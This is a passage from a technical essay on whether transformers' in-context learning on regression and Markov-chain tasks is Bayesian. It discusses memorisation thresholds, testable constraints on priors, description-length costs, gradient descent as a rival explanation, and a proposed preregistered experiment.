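$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert h-g\rVert^2 - \lVert h-m\rVert^2}{\lVert g-m\rVert^2}\right)$$

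With squared distances, this is exactly how far the network has moved along the straight line from ridge (0) to the memorising predictor (1), because errors in any other direction cancel out. Suppose the two predictors are a distance of 1 apart, and the network moves from 0.10 to 0.15 along the line while its squared error in other directions shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. Its squared distance from ridge falls from 0.11 to about 0.04, and its squared distance from the memorising predictor falls from 0.91 to 0.74, so it gets closer to both while memorising slightly more.

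The drift is therefore evidence that the network won't stay close to ridge permanently. If the drift continues after the other errors have gone, the network has to move away from ridge eventually. But the drift could also stop, as it did in the urn networks that levelled off under a constant learning rate. Wurgaft and colleagues note that when the list is so long that the two predictors almost agree, the time needed to memorise could approach infinity.

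Carroll and colleagues' results fit a slow drift. The researchers classify networks trained on 362 or more tasks as staying with ridge, but the networks with 362, 512 and 724 tasks had their lowest error on new tasks between steps 28,300 and 39,900. That error must have risen at least slightly over the remaining 110,000 or more steps. The lowest error comes near the end of training only for networks trained on 1,024 or more tasks.

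In the theory that Carroll and colleagues use, every network should eventually switch to memorising, because the advantage in loss grows faster than the penalty for complexity. They consider several reasons why this did not happen in their longer lists, but reach no firm conclusion. The networks may have lacked capacity or needed more training, or they may have lost the ability to change, since their complexity fell around when the switch should have begun. Training may also not follow the Bayesian theory at this point, in which case, they suggest, the threshold is an example of "non-Bayesian pre-training".

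Gibson and colleagues argue that there is a second threshold in the number of chains, above which networks generalise indefinitely. They measured how long networks generalised before their training loss fell below the lowest level that the generalising predictor can reach. This time grew so steeply with the number of chains that the best-fitting curve becomes infinite at about 7,000. Ignoring an offset in the fit, the curve implies that a network trained on 4,000 chains generalises for four times as long as one trained on 1,000, and a network trained on 6,000 for 36 times as long. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, puts the threshold at about 5,000.

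Gibson and colleagues suggest that the limit reflects capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the number of chains at which memorising stopped being worthwhile grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, and it fell tenfold when they removed one layer from the part that converts the vector into probabilities. This is good evidence that capacity limits memorising in the simplified circuit. The threshold in the full transformer is less certain. They inferred it by extending a curve, because nobody can observe a network generalising forever, and they acknowledge that a network whose loss is still falling slowly may eventually memorise.

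A capacity limit is much more plausible for their networks than for Carroll and colleagues'. A list of 7,000 chains contains 630,000 independent transition probabilities, which is a lot for a two-layer network that represents each position with 64 numbers. Carroll and colleagues' networks had 2.65 million weights, yet they stayed close to ridge with a list of 362 tasks, which contains only 2,896 numbers. Storing a list is easier than using it to make forecasts, so limited capacity may still be part of the reason. But slow learning seems the more likely explanation for those regression networks, and with enough additional training they would probably begin to memorise too.

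## Which constraints on the prior would make the account testable?

The formula that Wurgaft and colleagues propose could have put the switch to memorising in the wrong place, a risk that a prior fitted afterwards does not run. Five commitments would make the Bayesian account easier to refute:

- The prior comes from a named source, either the task list or the distribution that generated it. This rules out forecasts that are Bayesian only under some other prior. Ridge regression with a penalty ten times too large is exactly Bayesian for a Gaussian prior of variance 0.1, but no such distribution played any part in the regression experiments.
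- The theorist writes the prior down before measuring the network. This rules out no particular forecast, but any disagreement with the written forecasts then counts as a failure.
- The same prior applies to all prompts, whatever their length. This rules out a network that follows the task list after 4 examples and the generating distribution after 16.
- The likelihood stays fixed too. This rules out a network that behaves as if labels were noisier in longer prompts.
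- The training conditions determine the weight on each candidate prior. This rules out a switch between memorising and generalising at the wrong list length or training time.

Some experiments meet several of these conditions. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on regression problems with a new eight-number weight vector for every sequence, and varied the noise variance and the variance of the weight vectors. The Bayesian ridge penalty depends only on these two variances, so it can be calculated before training. For every combination of variances, the ridge predictor with that penalty matched the network better than the other predictors they tried. A network with a built-in bias toward one penalty would have failed this test.

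The same paper shows why the likelihood has to stay fixed. When the labels had no noise, the Bayesian prediction was ordinary least squares, using the shortest weight vector that fitted the examples if there were fewer than eight. Networks with eight or more layers matched this prediction, while those with two to four layers were closer to ridge regression, as though the labels were noisy. The shallower networks fail the test if the likelihood is fixed at the zero noise the experimenters used. Otherwise, a theorist could still call them Bayesian with a mistaken noise level.

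Longer prompts can also break this condition. The transformers that Cannella and colleagues trained on simulated counts have no position encodings, and each estimate depends only on the count being estimated and the proportions of the different counts in the input. Repeating the same data four times therefore leaves the estimates unchanged, although a Bayesian would treat four copies as four times the evidence. Suppose a network of this kind learned about coins only from prompts of four tosses. It would forecast a 0.67 probability of heads after 12 heads in 16 tosses, as it does after 3 in 4, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior would forecast 0.72.

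Cannella and colleagues show that the ideal network behaves as if the likelihood were raised to the power *n*/*n*_test, the training length divided by the test length, and their trained transformer came close to this. In regression, raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power 1/4 is equivalent to multiplying the noise variance by four. The network violates the fixed-likelihood condition, but the experimenters choose both lengths that determine the exponent, so a claim amended to include it is just as easy to refute as the original.

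### Four claims about the regression networks

The table applies these conditions to the transformers that Raventós and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues trained on finite lists of regression tasks.

| Claim about the prior | What would count against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It is the task list | Lower error than the memorising predictor on new tasks | Fails above about 64 tasks in the main model |
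| It is the generating distribution | Lower error than ridge on listed tasks | Fails for short lists |
| It is one or the other, whichever fits | Predictions far from both | Survives on most prompts, unless the tolerance is strict |
| It is a mixture with weights given by a formula | Predictions far from both, or a crossover in the wrong place | Fits well, after researchers fitted three constants |

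The claim that the prior is "one or the other" is hard to refute because nobody has said how far a network can be from both predictors before the claim counts as false. A network halfway between the two predictors matches neither, but it is still closer to each of them than they are to each other. Setting a tolerance in advance would make the claim stricter, but the claim would still not predict which prior the next network will follow.

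The formula does make that prediction, and similar formulas for simpler networks make predictions that experiments can confirm or refute. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) calculates that simplified attention models in 24 dimensions should cross over at about 40 tasks. In its experiments the crossover came between 24 and 48 tasks, which agrees with the calculation, though that range spans a factor of two.

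For linear attention, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds a transition when the number of tasks equals the number of dimensions, whatever distribution the test tasks come from. This rule would put the transition at 8 tasks for Raventós and colleagues' transformer, which was trained on eight-dimensional tasks, but that network followed the task list up to about 64 tasks. A formula therefore has to include the architecture among its training conditions or state which architectures it covers.

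Averaging over tasks can also hide a weakness in the mixture claim. Gibson and colleagues compared their network's loss on each listed Markov chain with the loss of the generalising predictor. With more than about 256 chains, the network had memorised only some of them. A mixture with one weight for the whole network should give it part of the memorising predictor's advantage on every chain. Checking each task separately is therefore a stricter test than checking the average, although some chains may look memorised simply because the network's errors happen to lower its loss on them.

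### The cost of choosing afterwards

A theorist who sees the results and then picks the better of two named priors has an unfair advantage, but a small one. The minimum description length principle, which treats explaining data as a way of compressing it, can measure this advantage. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives its simplest version, in which the best hypothesis *H* for data *D* minimises

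$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

Here *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the number needed to describe the data given that hypothesis. As *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, a choice that takes more bits to describe has to save correspondingly more bits on the data.

In this case the data are the network's forecasts. Suppose an experimenter records a network's forecast of heads after every possible prompt of up to nine tosses. There are 1,023 such prompts, and a forecast to two decimal places takes about 6.7 bits, so the full record takes about 6,800 bits. If the network follows one of two priors that the theorist named beforehand, one bit identifies the prior, which then determines all 1,023 forecasts. Identifying one prior from a list of a thousand would take only ten bits.

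If a theorist can instead choose any prior over arbitrary processes, a prior that consists only of the network's own process always fits. But describing that process means listing its forecast after every prompt, which takes the same 6,800 bits.

A freely chosen prior over coins falls between these extremes. Specifying weights on 100 possible biases, at seven bits each, takes about 700 bits. If such a prior reproduced the whole record, it would save about 6,100 bits, so it would be a real discovery even though someone had fitted it afterwards. The saving disappears in eight-dimensional regression. Dividing each coordinate into only ten values gives 100 million vectors, and specifying a separate weight for each would take more bits than the record of any ordinary experiment. These figures are rough because they depend on how precisely one records the weights.

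How often the theorist chooses a prior also matters. With 11 list lengths, a separate choice for each network takes 11 bits. If the theorist allows only one switch, from the task list to the generating distribution, it can go in 12 places, and specifying which one takes about 3.6 bits. A new choice for every prompt would take one bit per forecast, or 15 per cent of the record in the coin example.

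At seven bits each, the three constants in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would take about 21 bits to specify, compared with about 6,300 for the 900 or more separate weights that an earlier method would have needed. So it is reasonable to accept a few fitted constants, provided the same values apply to every list length and training time.

### The best case on each side

In the regression experiments, there is good reason to think the Bayesian account's priors weren't invented to fit. The experimenters had to write the generating distribution into their code to draw the tasks, so nobody chose the ridge penalty to suit the network. Akyürek and colleagues also found that the best-fitting penalty changed as predicted when they changed the distribution, which strengthens the case.

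Describing a language model's prior as "the distribution of tasks in its training text" gives no number to compare with the model's forecasts. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks, or how to measure their diversity. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) says that earlier studies could not distinguish Bayesian computation from learned heuristics in natural language, because nobody knows the true posterior there.

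Both arguments are sound because they concern different systems, so the success in regression is weak evidence for a claim about a language model's prior. Researchers can still fit a prior to a language model's forecasts on some prompts and test it on others. A prior that passes this test is a compact description of the model's behaviour, but the test doesn't show that the prior came from the training text.

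### A rival that gives nearly the same predictions

A close match with a fixed prior is good evidence for the Bayesian account only if other accounts predict something different. An obvious rival account is that the transformer runs gradient descent on a linear model. It would start with a regression vector of zero, repeatedly adjust it to reduce the squared error on the examples in the prompt, and stop early. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out one step of gradient descent in a fixed number of layers, but this doesn't show that trained transformers do so.

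Consider a single direction of the data. Let *S* be the sum of the squared inputs and *b* the least-squares coefficient. Up to a constant, half the squared error of a coefficient *w* is then *S*(*w* − *b*)²/2. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = S\,(b - w), \qquad w(0) = 0$$

If it stops at time *T*, the solution is

$$w_{\text{GD}} = \left(1 - e^{-TS}\right) b$$

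In one direction, the ridge formula with penalty λ reduces to

$$w_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{S}{S + \lambda}\, b$$

Both methods shrink the coefficient towards zero, and more so when *S* is small. In the table, the penalty is 0.25 and gradient descent stops at *T* = ln 5, or about 1.61, so that the two methods agree when *S* is 1.

| Sum of squared inputs, *S* | Share of *b* kept by ridge | Share kept by gradient descent | Prior variance that would make gradient descent Bayesian |
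|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.998 | 39 |

The two methods differ little in average error. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, matched each stopping time with a ridge penalty and proved that gradient descent's expected error in estimating the vector is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the best-tuned versions differed by only 0.36 per cent.

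The prompts in Raventós and colleagues' experiment also do little to distinguish the table's two methods. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, *S* ranges from roughly 1.4 to 47 across directions, and over that range the two methods' shares differ by at most about 0.07. A network that matches ridge closely on full-length prompts might therefore also be fairly close to gradient descent.

The last column of the table shows where the accounts part. Ali and colleagues point out that early-stopped gradient descent is itself an exact Bayesian estimator for any given set of inputs. In one direction, with noise variance σ², the prior it needs is a Gaussian with variance

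$$\frac{\sigma^2\left(e^{TS} - 1\right)}{S}$$

This variance depends on *S*, so the prior changes with the inputs. A theorist can call gradient descent Bayesian every time if they may choose a new prior for each prompt, but not if they have to use one prior for all prompts.

The rival gradient descent account needs similar constraints, because choosing a new stopping time for each prompt would make it as flexible as a Bayesian account with an unconstrained prior. The two accounts also don't always conflict. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) notes that many papers have shown that gradient descent can approximate a Bayes-optimal predictor. A network might therefore use gradient descent to get close to the Bayesian answer, and both accounts would then be roughly right.

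Several measurements could separate the accounts where their predictions differ:

- Give the network one prompt in which *S* is 0.25 in one direction and 2 in another. Then query it on many further inputs and fit the regression vector that its answers imply, as Akyürek and colleagues did. Ridge keeps 0.50 and 0.89 of the two coefficients, and gradient descent keeps 0.33 and 0.96. Stopping later doesn't rescue gradient descent, because raising 0.33 to 0.50 also raises 0.96 to 0.996.
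- Train on tasks from a non-Gaussian prior and double all the labels in a prompt. Gradient descent on a linear model then doubles its predictions, whatever the prior. The exact Bayesian predictor generally does not.
- Use a network that outputs a whole distribution, and check its spread. A prior and a likelihood together determine how uncertain each forecast should be. Gradient descent supplies only a single number, so its defenders need a further assumption.

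There is already some evidence of the kind that doubling the labels would provide. Panwar and colleagues' network, trained on vectors whose first number was 3 or −3, closely matched a Bayesian predictor whose answers are not proportional to the labels. Plain gradient descent on a linear model cannot produce such answers. The memorising predictor's answers aren't proportional to the labels either, so the rival explanation applies only to networks whose predictions resemble those of ridge regression.

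Examining the network's internal states has been less decisive. Akyürek and colleagues trained small auxiliary models to read quantities from a transformer's internal states. These recovered *X*ᵀ*y* from about layer 7 and the least-squares vector from about layer 12. But both gradient descent and direct ridge calculations use *X*ᵀ*y*, so finding it doesn't show which method the network uses.

### An experiment that could fail

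A modified version of the regression experiment could both meet all five conditions and test the rival. It would keep the eight-layer transformer, eight dimensions, 16 examples and noise variance of 0.25, but the network would output a distribution over intervals.

The main change would be to draw each entry of the regression vector from one of two Gaussians, chosen with equal probability, with means 0.9 and −0.9 and variance 0.19 each. The entries would still have mean 0 and variance 1, so ridge with a penalty of 0.25 would remain the best linear predictor, but it would no longer be the Bayesian predictor. The exact Bayesian predictor averages over 256 combinations of centres, which a computer can do easily.

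Suppose the prompt has one example, with input 1 in one coordinate and 0 in the others. The two predictors estimate that coordinate's coefficient as follows:

| Label | Exact predictor | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.60 |

The experimenters would vary the length of the task list from 8 to 131,072 and train several networks at each length, since chance affects the outcome near a crossover. They would also rescale each input coordinate at random for every training sequence. Otherwise, a theorist could excuse a failure on stretched inputs by saying the network had never seen any.

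The order of the steps matters:

1. Train networks on half of the list lengths, fit the three constants in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, and publish its predictions for the other half.
2. Publish a set of test prompts with the forecasts of the memorising predictor, the exact generalising predictor, ridge, and gradient descent with a single stopping time. Include short and long prompts, listed and new tasks, and stretched inputs.
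3. Train control networks that receive a new task for every sequence. Their distance from the exact generalising predictor sets the allowance for imperfect training.
4. Train networks on the remaining list lengths and compare their forecasts with the published ones.

If the control networks were closer to ridge than to the exact predictor, the experiment could not test the claims about task lists, because the network would be unable to use this prior even under ideal conditions. Otherwise, four results would count as failures:

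- Networks trained on the longest lists are closer to ridge than to the exact generalising predictor, by more than the allowance. The generating distribution is then not their prior. Aswadi and colleagues' method of sampling from the network's own outputs could check this independently, by showing whether the recovered entries form two clusters or one.
- The shares that a network keeps in different directions fit gradient descent better than any of the published Bayesian predictors. The rival then wins for that network, even if its average error is nearly Bayesian.
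- The balance between memorising and generalising that fits prompts of 4 examples does not fit prompts of 16. No single mixture then serves all prompt lengths.
- The crossover comes at less than half or more than twice the predicted list length. The formula then fails, even if some mixture fits every network.

Turnbull and Simon's explanation is that networks first learn only the mean and covariance of their tasks. This predicts a stage at which the networks are closer to ridge regression. If that happened, a Gaussian prior would fit the networks' point predictions well, but the experimenters would have named a different prior. Anyone who then proposed the Gaussian prior, or any other replacement, would have to publish its forecasts and test them on networks trained afterwards on tasks from another distribution.
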